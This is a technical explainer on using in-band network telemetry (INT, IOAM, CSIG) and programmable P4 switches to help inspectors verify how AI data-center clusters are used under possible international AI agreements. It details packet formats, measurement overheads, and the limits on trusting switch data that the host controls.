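# In-band network telemetry and programmable switches as a means of monitoring AI compute

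## What would an inspector want to learn from a network switch?

In-band network telemetry (INT) is a specification for having network switches record the path, delay and queueing of individual packets as they forward them. A programmable switch can run new programs loaded by its owner, and those programs can control what the switch records. Network engineers developed INT to find faults and congestion, and programmable switches to add functions without waiting for a new chip. Researchers who study how states could check compliance with an agreement on AI are interested in data center networks because the traffic between chips depends on the work the chips are doing. A record of that traffic might therefore show whether the owner has described the work truthfully. This is a proposal, and no agreement in force requires such records. Its merits depend first on how an AI cluster's networks fit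 together and what passes through their switches.

### The networks of an AI cluster

Developers train large AI models on accelerators, chips specialized for the arithmetic of machine learning. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). In *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) estimate how many GPUs it takes to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens (fragments of text). About 100 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs have enough memory for the parameters and the values stored with them during training, but finishing in 60 days would take about 18,500. That estimate assumes roughly six operations per parameter per token, with the chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed. Meta reported using more than 16,000.

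These GPUs divide the work in several ways at once. In Meta's layout, each group of eight shares the arithmetic within each layer of the model, and 16 such groups each hold a different stretch of layers, so 128 GPUs hold one complete copy. Xu and colleagues estimate that 145 copies would train side by side on different data. At each step, the copies have to combine their gradients, the corrections each has computed for the parameters.

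The most frequent exchanges, those within a layer, run over scale-up links, which are short, very fast connections that join accelerators into one unit. For the H100, that unit was typically a server of eight GPUs, but it has since grown to a rack. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, in which 72 GPUs can each exchange up to 1.8 terabytes per second with the others. For the newer Vera Rubin generation, Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* lists 3.6 terabytes per second for each GPU's scale-up connection, counting both directions, and 1.6 terabits per second for its connection to other racks. A byte is eight bits, so the connection to other racks is about a ninth as fast in each direction.

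The scale-out network joins the units to one another. It usually has two layers of switches. Servers connect to leaf switches, and spine switches connect the leaves. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 100 servers with eight H100s each. Each server has eight 400-gigabit-per-second ports for traffic between GPUs. They connect to the eight leaf switches in the server's half of the cluster, and each of the 16 leaves connects to all eight spines. A packet between two servers therefore crosses either one leaf or two leaves and a spine. Larger clusters have more layers. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta network that connects more than 100,000 GPUs, with three layers of switches in each building and direct links between buildings.

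Most of the telemetry discussed here is for Ethernet, the standard that SAKURAONE and Meta's network both use. But NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* guide for its Rubin NVL8 servers specifies InfiniBand, a rival standard, for traffic between GPUs and reserves Ethernet for storage and management. Records from the Ethernet switches in such a cluster would not include any traffic between GPUs.

Training data and checkpoints (saved snapshots of a model in training) travel over a storage network. In the AMD cluster described in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025), this network is physically separate from the training network but shares wires with management traffic. A cluster's links to the outside world have much less capacity than its internal network. For 512 servers with eight GPUs each, NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* guide to the B300 generation recommends at least two outside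 links of 100 gigabits per second each. The 4,096 GPUs inside have 800 gigabits per second each, which in total is about 16,000 times the capacity of those two links.

### One packet through a switch

When a GPU in one server sends gradients to a GPU in another, a network card reads the numbers from the sending GPU's memory and splits them into packets of at most a few kilobytes. The numbers in each packet are its payload. The card puts headers in front of the payload, which are short fields that give the sender's and receiver's addresses, the protocol in use and the packet's place in the transfer. AI clusters on Ethernet mostly use RoCEv2, a protocol that lets servers write directly into one another's memory and carries each message inside ordinary UDP internet packets. A flow is a series of packets with the same source, destination and protocol fields.

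When the packet arrives at the leaf switch, the switch's ASIC, a chip built for forwarding packets, reads the headers and looks up the destination address in a table of the ports that lead there. Often there are several, one for each spine. A conventional switch chooses among them using a number computed from five header fields (two addresses, two port numbers and the protocol), so every packet of a flow takes the same path. NVIDIA's Spectrum-X switches instead choose a port for each packet according to the load at that moment (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026, *NVIDIA Spectrum-X*). Observing one packet's path therefore establishes the path of its whole flow only if the switches use the conventional method.

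If the chosen port is busy, the packet waits in a queue in the switch's memory. Queues build up easily in AI clusters because many GPUs reach the same point in their calculation and send data at the same time. Khashab and colleagues studied how fast a switch with 256 output ports must react to send each packet to the shortest queue. The queues stayed short when the switch's choice lagged 100 nanoseconds behind their state. With a lag of one microsecond, they grew almost fivefold, and at 2.5 microseconds the choice was effectively random. When the packet reaches the front of its queue, it leaves for the spine, where the same steps repeat.

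All of this happens in hardware at the full speed of the links, in the part of the switch called the data plane. The control plane is software on an ordinary processor in the same box. It works out routes, fills in the lookup tables and accepts administrators' commands. In SAKURAONE the ASIC is Broadcom's Tomahawk 5, with a capacity of 51.2 terabits per second, and the software is SONiC, an open operating system that runs on switches from many makers. At full capacity, the switch would forward about 1.5 billion 4,096-byte packets each second. No ordinary processor could examine each one, so any record of individual packets has to begin in the data plane.

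After a plain switch forwards a packet, its only record of that packet is slightly higher totals in its counters. Telemetry provides a fuller record. It consists of measurements that network equipment makes of its own traffic and state and sends to a collector.

### Host and inspector

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that such measurements might help solve. A host, which may be a company or a government, owns and runs a data center and has to show that it follows agreed rules. An inspector, which may be a government body or a third party, checks that it does. The paper calls them the "Prover" and the "Verifier". The host declares which large clusters it has and what large-scale work it uses them for. A large cluster has thousands of high-end AI chips, and large-scale work is the amount of computing that so many chips can do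 over several months.

The inspector then has four claims to check. Baker and colleagues number them as subgoals, and the examples of cheating here are illustrations.

| Subgoal | Claim to check | How a host might cheat | Would network records help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared uses of compute are accurate | It declares a chatbot service and trains a new model | Yes, in part |
| 1.B | Declared work has the required properties | It declares a model honestly but skips a required safety test | Hardly |
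| 2.A | Declared clusters run no large undeclared work | It declares a job on half the chips and hides a second job on the rest | Yes |
| 2.B | No large undeclared clusters exist | It builds a secret data center | No |

Baker and colleagues assign network taps, separate devices that copy the traffic on a link, to the same two claims, 1.A and 2.A. They add that a host that intends to cheat will do so on the claim where detection is least likely. Perfect records from every switch in a declared data center would not reveal a secret one.

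Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes the worst case, in which the inspector and the host are each a state acting together with all its companies and have the best hacking capabilities in the world. The inspector fears that the host is secretly running forbidden work. The host fears that the inspector will use the inspection to steal its model weights, code and training data. Collecting more evidence reassures the inspector but gives the host more reason to fear theft.

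A host that breaks an agreement while remaining a party to it must avoid detection every time, which gives the inspector one advantage. Cankaya draws on a result from cryptography showing that cheating stops being worthwhile once the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. Checking random samples may therefore be enough, though it helps less if the host can pass off every anomaly as a broken cable or a software bug.

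None of this technology is ready for use. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that most of the methods they surveyed would need years of research and development. Baker and colleagues (2025) wrote that many of the technologies still had to be built or seriously tested.

### Why the network is a natural place to look

A run that needs thousands of accelerators has to move data among them. In the Llama example, each of the 128 GPUs that hold one copy of the model is responsible for about 3.2 billion parameters. Suppose that each gradient value takes two bytes and that the copies combine their gradients by the common ring method, in which each participant passes partial sums to its neighbor. By the formula that Xu and colleagues give for this method, every GPU then sends about 12.6 gigabytes each time the 145 copies synchronize,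 which takes a 400-gigabit port a quarter of a second at full speed. This exchange repeats for weeks, at nearly the same moments across thousands of ports.

In inference, a finished model answers requests. Meta serves Llama 3.1 405B from groups of 16 GPUs, and separate groups normally exchange nothing while they generate text. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an agreement could use this difference from training by requiring chips to sit in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and only slow links out of it. Such groups could still generate text efficiently but could not efficiently pool their gradients with other groups.

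The contrast has limits. A 16-GPU service inside a 72-GPU rack can keep all its internal exchanges on scale-up links, which bypass the leaf switches. A quiet scale-out network could therefore mean that the chips are idle or that they are busy with inference. In addition, Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let several sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, carry out one large run together. That would weaken any rule of thumb that assumes training must produce a certain amount of traffic.

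### Contents, metadata and counters

The contents of the packets would be the most informative evidence. With a sample of payloads, an inspector could repeat some of the calculations on trusted chips and compare the results. But the payloads are the gradients, weights and user data that the host most wants to protect, and if the host encrypts them, they are useless without the key. The volume of data is also a problem. Baker and colleagues calculate that one tap storing everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds at the most, and they call working back from captured traffic to the program that produced it an unsolved problem. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya proposes a compromise in which the taps log only the headers and a hash of each message, a short fingerprint that changes if the message does. The host keeps the contents and produces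 some of them later if the inspector asks.

Device counters, at the other extreme, are running figures for each port, such as bytes sent, packets dropped or the greatest length of a queue. They take up almost no space and reveal little confidential information. A port that moved a thousand terabytes in a day was plainly busy, but the total does not show which machines exchanged the data or whether they were running one job or two.

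Metadata lies between the two. It records when a packet passed, its source, destination, path and size, and how long it waited, but not what it carried. An inspector might find from such records that 4,000 GPUs exchange large bursts every few seconds in a cluster whose host has declared a chatbot service. The records would not identify the model or its training data. How much this limit matters depends on the agreement. Cankaya argues that coarse facts, such as the total computation in a training run or the split between training and inference, are not enough to stop covert work, because rules may well concern which models run and for what purpose. Coarse facts are much more useful for an agreement that only bans training runs above a certain size, one of the cases Scher and Thiergart examine. Metadata can also be sensitive, since the pattern of flows reveals how the host divides up its training,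 and Cankaya lists usage patterns among the secrets that monitoring equipment could leak.

Switches are an attractive source of metadata because they already handle every packet that crosses the scale-out network, so the inspector might not need a new device on every link. But the host owns the switches, and its machines write the packet headers. Cankaya notes that the position of a physical wire is stronger evidence of where data went than the addresses in a packet. The proposal therefore depends on whether switches can supply metadata that is useful for checking what a cluster is doing, and whether the inspector can trust that metadata.

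## How does in-band telemetry record a packet's path, delay and queues?

For many years, engineers had to use indirect evidence to work out why packets arrived late. Ping measures the round trip to another machine, traceroute sends test packets to find a likely route, and sFlow copies an occasional packet for inspection. None of these tools shows how long a given packet waited in a given switch. Lee and Hira (2022), in *Inband Network Telemetry (INT)*, call them primitive and note that temporary faults were especially hard to trace.

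INT combines ideas from two 2014 papers. *I Know What Your Packet Did Last Hop* described packet histories, in which a collector pieces together a packet's route from "postcards", short reports that the switches send separately. In *Millions of Little Minions*, the packets themselves carry small instructions for the switches to execute. Engineers demonstrated INT at a conference in 2015, and P4.org released the first INT specification that September. P4.org maintains P4, a language for programming how a switch or network card reads, changes and forwards packets.

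Version 2.1 of the *In-band Network Telemetry (INT) Dataplane Specification* is dated November 11, 2020. A P4.org working group wrote it with contributions from Alibaba, Arista, Cisco, Dell, Intel and others. In March 2026, P4.org's page *P4 Language and Related Specifications* still listed it as the current version, next to a working draft.

### Who does what

The specification divides the work among three roles. An INT source selects packets and attaches a request for measurements. A transit hop supplies measurements as the packet passes. The sink removes everything that INT added, so it never reaches the receiving software. One device can play several roles at once, and both switches and network cards can take part. In a cluster with leaf and spine switches, the sender's leaf could be the source, the spine a transit hop and the receiver's leaf the sink. The servers would then need no changes.

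The results go to a collector, which the working group calls the monitoring system. All the devices belong to one INT domain, meaning a single organization runs them, and the specification assumes they are trustworthy.

The source selects packets using a table in its data plane called the flow watchlist. Each entry matches certain header fields, such as a range of addresses or a protocol. An entry might select all RoCEv2 packets between two racks. The source adds INT instructions to packets that match an entry and forwards the rest without leaving any INT record. The host fills in the watchlist, so an inspector would have to know its contents before concluding anything from an absence of records.

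A match does not always lead to a report, because the companion *Telemetry Report Format Specification* (2020) allows a switch to report only significant events, such as a flow moving to a new path or a marked change in its delay at one switch. Manufacturers decide what counts as significant. This suits network engineers, who rarely need reports on normal traffic, but is much less useful to an inspector, because a training run that repeats the same exchange for weeks over stable paths might trigger very few reports.

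A switch can also send a report when it discards a matching packet or when a packet enters a congested queue. The congestion reports identify both the large flows that fill the queue and the small flows that they delay.

### Three ways to deliver the measurements

INT-XD, short for "export data", leaves the packet unchanged. Each switch has its own watchlist and sends its own reports to the collector, as in the postcard scheme of 2014. A packet that crosses two leaf switches and a spine switch can therefore produce three reports, which the collector has to match up. The working group defined no standard number to identify a flow. Instead, a report normally includes the beginning of the original packet, from which the collector can read the addresses and other header fields. If the switch copies past the headers, the report also contains part of the payload, which the host may want to protect.

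In INT-MX ("embed instructions"), the source writes instructions into the packet. The switches along the path follow them and send their own reports to the collector. The packet grows only at the source and stays that size until the sink removes the instructions. The source can also insert a sequence number, which helps the collector match reports from different switches.

INT-MD ("embed data") is the original form. The source writes the request and its own measurements into the packet, each later switch adds its measurements, and the sink removes the whole collection and may send it to the collector as one report. This saves the collector most of the matching work but alters the packet more than the other modes do. If a switch drops the packet partway, the measurements in it are lost. Operators can compensate by combining modes, with the sink reporting on tracked flows and each switch reporting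 its own drops and congestion directly.

All three modes also work on copies of packets and on artificial probe packets, which the source can mark for the sink to discard. Probes measure the state of the network without altering real traffic, which is often enough for an engineer. They would not show an inspector which GPUs are exchanging data, because the operator chooses where the probes go.

### The header and its requests

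INT-MD adds 16 bytes of headers to the packet, in addition to any measurements. Four of these bytes form a shim header, which gives the type and length of what follows and can store an original header value for the sink to restore. The other 12 bytes are the INT header, whose most important field is a 16-bit instruction bitmap. Most bits in the bitmap stand for a particular measurement, and the source sets a bit to 1 to request that measurement from every switch.

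| Bit | Item | Bytes per switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Node ID, the number that identifies the switch | 4 |
| 1 | Interfaces (usually physical ports) where the packet entered and left | 4 |
| 2 | Hop latency, the time the packet spent in the switch | 4 |
| 3 | Queue number and queue occupancy, the amount of traffic in the queue | 4 |
| 4 | Time of arrival | 8 |
| 5 | Time of departure | 8 |
| 6 | A second pair of interface numbers, for example for logical interfaces | 8 |
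| 7 | Load on the outgoing link | 4 |
| 8 | Buffer number and occupancy, for memory that several queues share | 4 |
| 15 | Checksum complement, which keeps the packet's error check valid | 4 |

Bits 9 to 14 are reserved for later use. An operator can define further items in a separate pair of fields. In one example from the specification, a gateway inserts the hardware address of a sending device that does not support INT.

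Early versions of INT gave every item four bytes, but the working group doubled timestamps to eight bytes in January 2020. A four-byte nanosecond counter returns to zero after 4.3 seconds, while an eight-byte counter lasts for centuries. The longer timestamps would matter in records that cover weeks of training.

Another field sets the number of bytes each transit hop should add. A switch adds exactly that many or none, and it places its measurements in front of those already there. The collector can then cut the stack into equal pieces and read the path backward from the last switch. Suppose a source requests the first four items for a packet going from a server on leaf 4 to a server on leaf 11. The stack might look like this, with invented but realistic values and the newest entry first:

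| Switch | Port in | Port out | Hop latency | Queue occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf 11 | 34 | 7 | 12.8 microseconds | 600,000 bytes |
| Spine 2 | 4 | 11 | 0.8 microseconds | 0 bytes |
| Leaf 4 | 12 | 34 | 0.9 microseconds | 5,000 bytes |

Nearly all of the delay inside the switches occurred at leaf 11. A port that sends 400 gigabits per second takes 12 microseconds to empty a queue of 600,000 bytes, so the queue accounts for almost the entire wait. The queue probably formed because several servers were sending to port 7 at once.

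The entry for leaf 4 includes the port on which the packet arrived, which an ordinary flow record may lack. An inspector who had checked the cabling would know which server is connected to port 12, regardless of the address that server wrote into the header, but the evidence is still only as reliable as the host's switch.

The source sets a hop limit of at most 255, and each switch that adds measurements lowers the remaining count by one. When the count reaches zero, later switches add no measurements and set a flag, E, to show that the record is incomplete. The limit keeps a packet from growing indefinitely if a routing fault sends it in a loop.

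The other limit is the largest packet that a link will accept. If the new measurements would make the packet too large for the outgoing link, the switch can leave them out and set a flag called M. The flag shows that at least one switch is missing from the record, but not which one. The switch can also make room by sending the measurements gathered so far to the collector and removing them from the packet. The specification forbids splitting the packet.

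### How much the packet grows

For a detailed record, a source might request the first six items, and each switch would then add 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 8 + 8 = 32 bytes. A packet can cross five switches in a three-layer network, so it can collect 160 bytes of measurements, or 176 bytes including the 16 fixed bytes. Leaving out the two timestamps reduces the amount each switch adds from 32 bytes to 16.

| Request | Bytes per switch | Total for five switches | Share of a 4,096-byte packet | Share of a 1,024-byte packet |
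|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six items | 32 | 176 | 4.3% | 17.2% |
| First four items | 16 | 96 | 2.3% | 9.4% |

The packet reaches its full size only at the end of its path. If the first and last switches act as source and sink, the packet carries at most 144 extra bytes on any link, because the fifth switch removes the stack before sending the packet on. The full 176 bytes cross a link only if the receiving network card is the sink. The working group still recommends configuring links to accept packets larger by the full amount.

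An overhead of 4 percent may be tolerable for large gradient transfers, which mostly fill their packets. But a short packet of 64 bytes would grow to 240 bytes, nearly four times its original size. A watchlist could exclude small control messages if their headers distinguish them from other traffic.

Without the timestamps, hop latency still shows how long the packet spent in each switch, and the collector can record when each report arrives. Those arrival times might be accurate enough to detect a burst of traffic that recurs every few seconds, but they would not be accurate enough to put the packets of a single burst in order.

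These figures apply to INT-MD. INT-MX adds 16 bytes to a packet regardless of how many switches it crosses, and INT-XD adds none. In every mode, the reports also use network capacity, and their volume can be a bigger obstacle than the growth in packet size.

### What the values leave open

The specification fixes the position and size of each value but leaves most of the meaning to the manufacturer. Queue occupancy can be measured in bytes, packets or cells (the fixed-size blocks into which a switch ASIC divides its memory), so a value of 1,000 could mean a trivial queue on one model and a substantial one on another. Switches can also calculate the load on a link in different ways, such as a moving average or a count over fixed intervals, and a short burst that is obvious with one method may not be visible with the other.

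Each timestamp gives the switch's local time, in a unit the manufacturer chooses. Subtracting a packet's arrival time from its departure time gives the hop latency, which is the time spent inside one switch. Both timestamps come from the same device, so this doesn't require synchronized clocks, but the time between two switches is meaningful only if their clocks agree. Even hop latency depends on where in the chip the manufacturer starts and stops the measurement.

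The numbers that identify switches and ports also need interpretation, because an administrator normally assigns the node IDs, and an interface number may refer to a physical port or to a logical interface made up of several ports. Reconstructing a path therefore requires an accurate map of the network. P4.org began work on a machine-readable format in which devices could describe their own units and definitions, but version 2.1 assumes that the collector receives this information separately. An inspector would therefore have to get documentation for every switch model in the cluster and test whether it is correct.

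A switch may also be unable to supply a requested item. In INT-MD, it then fills the space with ones, a reserved value that means "invalid". In INT-MX, where switches send their own reports, it leaves the item out and marks it as absent. Both responses are legitimate, since some chips can process only a limited number of requests. An inspector would need to establish in advance what each switch model can measure. Otherwise a host could turn off an inconvenient measurement and claim that the hardware doesn't support it.

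A device that does not support INT adds no data, so a path that includes one can look shorter than it is. Version 2.1 of the working group's specification describes how to detect this by comparing the INT hop count with the packet's time to live, a counter that each router lowers by one. If the time to live has fallen by five and the hop count by only four, one device did not take part. That version leaves the header that would carry the starting values to a later revision, although operators can define their own fields for some such purposes.

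### Applying INT to RoCEv2

INT needs special handling for RoCEv2 packets, which have Ethernet, IP and UDP headers followed by a RoCE header and the payload. INT can insert its shim, header and measurements directly after the UDP header, which pushes the RoCE header further back. The switches and the sink then need some way to tell that INT data is present.

One way to mark a packet as carrying INT data is to change the destination port number in its UDP header. The shim stores the original number so that the sink can restore it. Conventional switches use five header fields, including the destination port, to choose a packet's path, so the working group warns that packets with INT data are likely to take a different path.

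If the source instruments every packet of a flow, the record is correct, but INT has probably moved the whole flow to a different path. If the source instruments only one packet in a thousand, the record may show a path that the other 999 never take. An engineer could then overlook the congested link that is slowing the training run, and an inspector could assign the flow to the wrong spine switch. The recorded endpoints would still be correct in either case. The port number has less effect on the path in switches such as NVIDIA's Spectrum-X, which route each packet separately.

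Version 0.5 of *In-band Network Telemetry (INT)* (2017) already called the port method more intrusive than the main alternative, marking INT packets in the IP header field that indicates priority. The working group removed the port method in April 2018 and introduced a revised form in January 2020.

Marking the priority field leaves the five fields intact, but many networks use that field to decide which queue a packet joins. Unless the operator programs every switch to treat marked and unmarked packets the same way, the marked packets may wait in a different queue, and their recorded delays will not represent the traffic under study. An operator with no spare priority values can instead insert a fixed 64-bit pattern after the UDP header. This adds another eight bytes, and there is a small chance that ordinary data will be mistaken for the pattern.

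The working group also advises against applying INT to traffic without congestion control, which makes senders slow down when the network is full, because the extra bytes would worsen an overload. TCP has congestion control built in. RoCEv2 runs over UDP, which does not, so it depends on the network cards or the software above them to provide it. Whether the advice rules out INT on a particular cluster therefore depends on how the host has configured its equipment. The advice is not binding, and an operator may apply INT to uncontrolled traffic after planning for the additional load, for instance by limiting its rate.

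INT-XD avoids the problems with packet headers because it leaves RoCEv2 packets unchanged. This helps an inspector considerably, since the host could not object that monitoring changes the paths or size of its training traffic, and the records would describe the cluster as it normally runs. The switches would still have to generate the reports and the network would have to carry them.

### IOAM and Inband Flow Analyzer

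Other groups developed similar formats alongside INT, including the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardizes internet protocols. Its format is called In Situ Operations, Administration, and Maintenance (IOAM). *Data Fields for In Situ Operations, Administration, and Maintenance (IOAM)* (RFC 9197; Brockners, Bhandari and Mizrahi, 2022) defines data that devices add to a packet as it travels, including identifiers, timestamps, delay and queue depth. It defines these fields separately from the protocols that carry them, so the same fields can travel inside several kinds of packet. RFC 9197 has been a Proposed Standard, the first level of IETF standardization, since May 2022.

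A companion standard, RFC 9326, adds Direct Exporting, in which the packet carries only a request and each device exports its own measurements. INT-MX works in much the same way, and the P4.org working group says an early draft of Direct Exporting inspired it.

Inband Flow Analyzer also collects measurements inside the packet at each switch. The INT specification compares it to INT-MD applied to copied packets or probes. Inband Flow Analyzer has circulated as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit and that expires after six months unless renewed.

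These formats can all record roughly the same facts, so for an inspector the choice among them matters less than what the switches in a given cluster can produce. The formats differ more in size. IETF's *Path Tracing* (2023), another draft, can trace a 14-hop path with a 40-byte header, while INT-MD with the first six items would need 464 bytes for 14 switches. Path Tracing still records the interfaces, delays and link loads along the path, but the draft applies only to networks that use particular routing methods.

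### Google's CSIG

Much of the recent work on in-band telemetry aims to control traffic rather than to document it. Lee and Hira describe HPCC, a 2019 method in which the receiver returns INT measurements to the sender, which adjusts its sending rate with every acknowledgment. A sender that adjusts this frequently has little use for a full account of every switch and mainly needs to know about the bottleneck on the path. Lee and Hira say that the size of the INT stack and the work of processing it are a problem for this kind of control.

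The compact form of Google's Congestion Signaling (CSIG) is a four-byte tag in the Ethernet header, described in *Congestion Signaling (CSIG) for Linux TCP Data Center Networking* (Sharma, 2025). Sixteen bits identify the tag, three select the type of signal, one is spare, five hold the value and seven indicate where the bottleneck is. The sender requests one of three signals: the least free capacity on any link, the least free capacity as a share of the link's total, or the longest delay at any switch. Each switch overwrites the value in the tag only if its own is worse. The receiver then sends the result back to the sender.

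Different signals can pick out different links. On Sharma's example path, the link with the least free capacity has 20 of its 100 gigabits per second free, while the link with the smallest free share has 100 of its 800 free, or 12.5 percent. The longest delay is 18 microseconds. Each packet collects only one of these three figures, as a five-bit value that can distinguish 32 levels.

In return, the tag stays the same size however many switches the packet crosses, adding 0.1 percent to a 4,096-byte packet. CSIG's supporters argued to the IEEE, the engineering society that standardizes Ethernet, that headers which grow at every switch run into packet size limits, add delay and complexity to the switch, work poorly when one packet travels inside another, and add a lot of overhead to small packets.

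Google has used CSIG at scale. *CSIG* (Ravi, Karp and colleagues, 2026) reports that a congestion control method based on it cut the median time of remote requests by 20 percent in production and reduced unclaimed bandwidth by 60 percent. The team tested the tag on five generations of switch hardware, the fastest with a capacity of 102.4 terabits per second. Sharma describes a production cluster in which CSIG showed that the links leading up from the leaf switches were the most frequent bottleneck. After Google changed how it balanced the load, the bottleneck moved to other layers.

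Ravi, Dukkipati and colleagues submitted the format to the IETF as a draft, *Congestion Signaling (CSIG)* (2024), which expired in August 2024. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium then took up the work. AMD, Arista, Broadcom, Cisco, Meta, Microsoft and others had announced that group in 2023 to adapt Ethernet to AI and scientific computing, according to *Ultra Ethernet’s Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025). In *Congestion Signaling* (2025), the consortium announced plans to include CSIG in version 1.1 of its specification in early 2026, with an additional eight-byte tag for finer measurements and for AI networks that span several data centers. Kerner covered version 1.1 in October in *Ultra Ethernet 1.1 extends the specification to scale-up networks* (2026), and Broadcom (2026) lists CSIG as part of it.

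| Format | What it records | Where the measurements go | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT 2.1 | Path, delay, queues and link load at each switch | Into the packet or into separate reports | Current P4.org specification |
| IOAM | Similar items at each device | Into the packet | IETF Proposed Standard |
| IOAM Direct Exporting | Similar items at each device | Into separate reports | IETF Proposed Standard |
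| Inband Flow Analyzer | Similar items at each switch | Into the packet | Internet-Draft, not a standard |
| CSIG | One value for the worst point on the path | Into the packet, then back to the sender | Part of Ultra Ethernet 1.1 |

CSIG is much less useful to an inspector than to an engineer. The tag does not list the switches a packet crossed, and its seven location bits are meant to identify the stage of the network with the bottleneck, such as the links above the leaf switches. The tag also starts and ends at the servers, which belong to the host. Switches update it as packets pass, but only the communicating servers read the final value. An inspector who wanted reports from the switches would need INT or something like it, although a November 2025 presentation to the IEEE suggested that future work on CSIG might allow postcards from inside the network.

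## What can a program inside a switch do, and which switches can run one?

INT offers a fixed list of measurements, which does not include, for example, how many bytes one server has sent to another since midnight. A programmable switch can keep that total because its owner can load a program that determines which header fields the switch reads, what it calculates from them and what it stores between packets.

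### From parser to deparser

*Fletch* (2025), a proposal to speed up file storage with programmable switches, describes the usual design of these switches. Ingress pipelines process packets when they arrive, a traffic manager then holds the packets in queues, and egress pipelines process them before they leave.

An arriving packet first reaches a parser, which reads the headers in order. For example, a number in the Ethernet header shows whether an IP header comes next, and a number in the IP header shows whether UDP follows. The parser copies the fields it needs into a small, fast store that travels with the packet through the pipeline, while the chip holds the payload elsewhere. A program that only counts and times packets therefore doesn't need to read the host's gradients or weights. But the hardware doesn't guarantee their secrecy, because the switch can also duplicate entire packets,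 a function that *Comprehensive Verification of Packet Processing* (2024) includes in its account of Intel's Tofino chip.

The header fields then go through a series of match-action stages. Each stage has its own memory, which holds one or more tables. The stage compares certain fields, called the key, with the entries in a table. If an entry matches, the stage performs the action named in that entry, using data stored with it. In ordinary forwarding, the key is the destination address, the action is "send" and the data is a port number. If no entry matches, the stage performs a default action, such as dropping the packet.

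An action can also update a register, a block of memory whose values last from one packet to the next. Registers allow a program to count, because the pipeline otherwise keeps nothing about a packet after it leaves.

After the ingress stages, the packet joins a queue in the traffic manager, a part of the chip that the owner can configure but not program. When the packet reaches the front of the queue, it enters an egress pipeline with its own parser and match-action stages. A deparser then puts the headers, with any changes, back in front of the payload.

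### What P4 fixes and what the control plane adds

The Open Networking Foundation's specification of P4 restricts the language to the data plane. A P4 program defines the header formats, the tables and their keys, the actions each table may use, the size of the registers and the order of processing. The chip's manufacturer supplies a compiler that fits the program to the hardware. A P4 program usually needs changes to run on a different chip design, because each design has its own arrangement of programmable and fixed parts.

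The program usually leaves the tables empty. The control plane fills them while the switch runs, often through P4Runtime, a standard interface for adding, changing and removing entries. P4.org released version 1.5.0 of P4Runtime in 2025. P4.org's annual review, *P4* (2026), describes new support for ways of spreading packets over several ports, which machine learning networks commonly need.

Changing a switch's table entries can greatly change its behavior. Zhu, Chen and Kim (2025), in *Towards Practical and Usable In-network Classification*, load one general program that can run several kinds of machine learning model, and change models by replacing only the table entries. Loading a new program would interrupt forwarding. They cite an interruption of around 50 milliseconds for Tofino, but warn that the total effect on a network with many switches could be considerable.

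An inspector would need to know the table entries as well as the program, just as with INT's flow watchlist.

A switch that "supports P4" may not be able to run an inspector's program. xrdocs' *Introduction to P4 and P4Runtime* (2018) explains that developers first compiled P4 programs to run on programmable chips, and that the industry then extended P4 to fixed-function chips. On a fixed-function chip, a P4 program can describe what the hardware already does, so that software can control the chip through P4Runtime, but the program cannot add a new measurement.

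### A short monitoring program

The following program counts the bytes in selected flows and reports packets that wait too long. It is in simplified pseudocode, and P4 code would need more detail.

```
table watched_flows              (the control plane fills in the entries)
    compare:  source address, destination address, protocol
    supply:   flow_number, limit

register bytes_seen[10000]       (keeps its values between packets)

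for each packet that leaves its queue:
    if watched_flows has a matching entry:
        total = add packet_length to bytes_seen[flow_number]
        wait  = time_now - arrival_time
        if wait > limit:
            report flow_number, total, wait, time_now
    forward the packet
```

Suppose the control plane has added an entry for traffic from server A to server B, with flow number 17 and a limit of 10 microseconds. A packet of 4,200 bytes arrives, and the ingress pipeline attaches its arrival time. After waiting in the queue, the packet enters the egress pipeline and matches the table entry. The program adds 4,200 to position 17 of the register, then subtracts the arrival time from the current time. If the result is 12.8 microseconds, as at leaf 11 in the INT example, it exceeds the limit, so the switch makes a short copy of the packet, writes the four values into it and sends it to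 the collector. The original packet continues to server B unchanged.

The calculated wait is slightly inaccurate because it includes the time spent in the ingress pipeline, which is usually small. It also leaves out the last steps before transmission, because on Tofino only the control plane can read exactly when a packet leaves. *Improving Network Clock Synchronization by Marking Congestion* (Deshpande, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) mentions this restriction as an obstacle to synchronizing clocks within the data plane. The error hardly matters for detecting recurring bursts of traffic.

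The size of the counter matters more. A 32-bit byte counter on a busy 400-gigabit port would return to zero after 86 milliseconds, a problem INT's early timestamps also had. A 64-bit counter would take more than 11 years to do so.

A host could also stop this program from reporting, without changing its code, by setting the limit to one second. Even with a reasonable limit, a steady training run may rarely trigger a report, which is also a weakness of INT's event reports. An inspector would do better with a report each time a flow's total passes another 2<sup>30</sup> bytes, about a gigabyte. The program can check for this by dropping the last 30 binary digits of the old and new totals and comparing what remains. A flow that filled a 400-gigabit port would then produce about 47 reports per second, regardless of how long its packets waited.

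### Why the program has to be small

A pipeline is fast because every stage works on a different packet at the same time. *Towards Signal Processing In Networks* (Ono, Morikawa and colleagues, 2026) assumes a clock speed of 1.5 gigahertz for Tofino 2. If a new packet enters on every clock cycle, each stage has two-thirds of a nanosecond before the next packet arrives. A longer calculation would delay the packets behind it, so the chips' designers restricted what a program can do.

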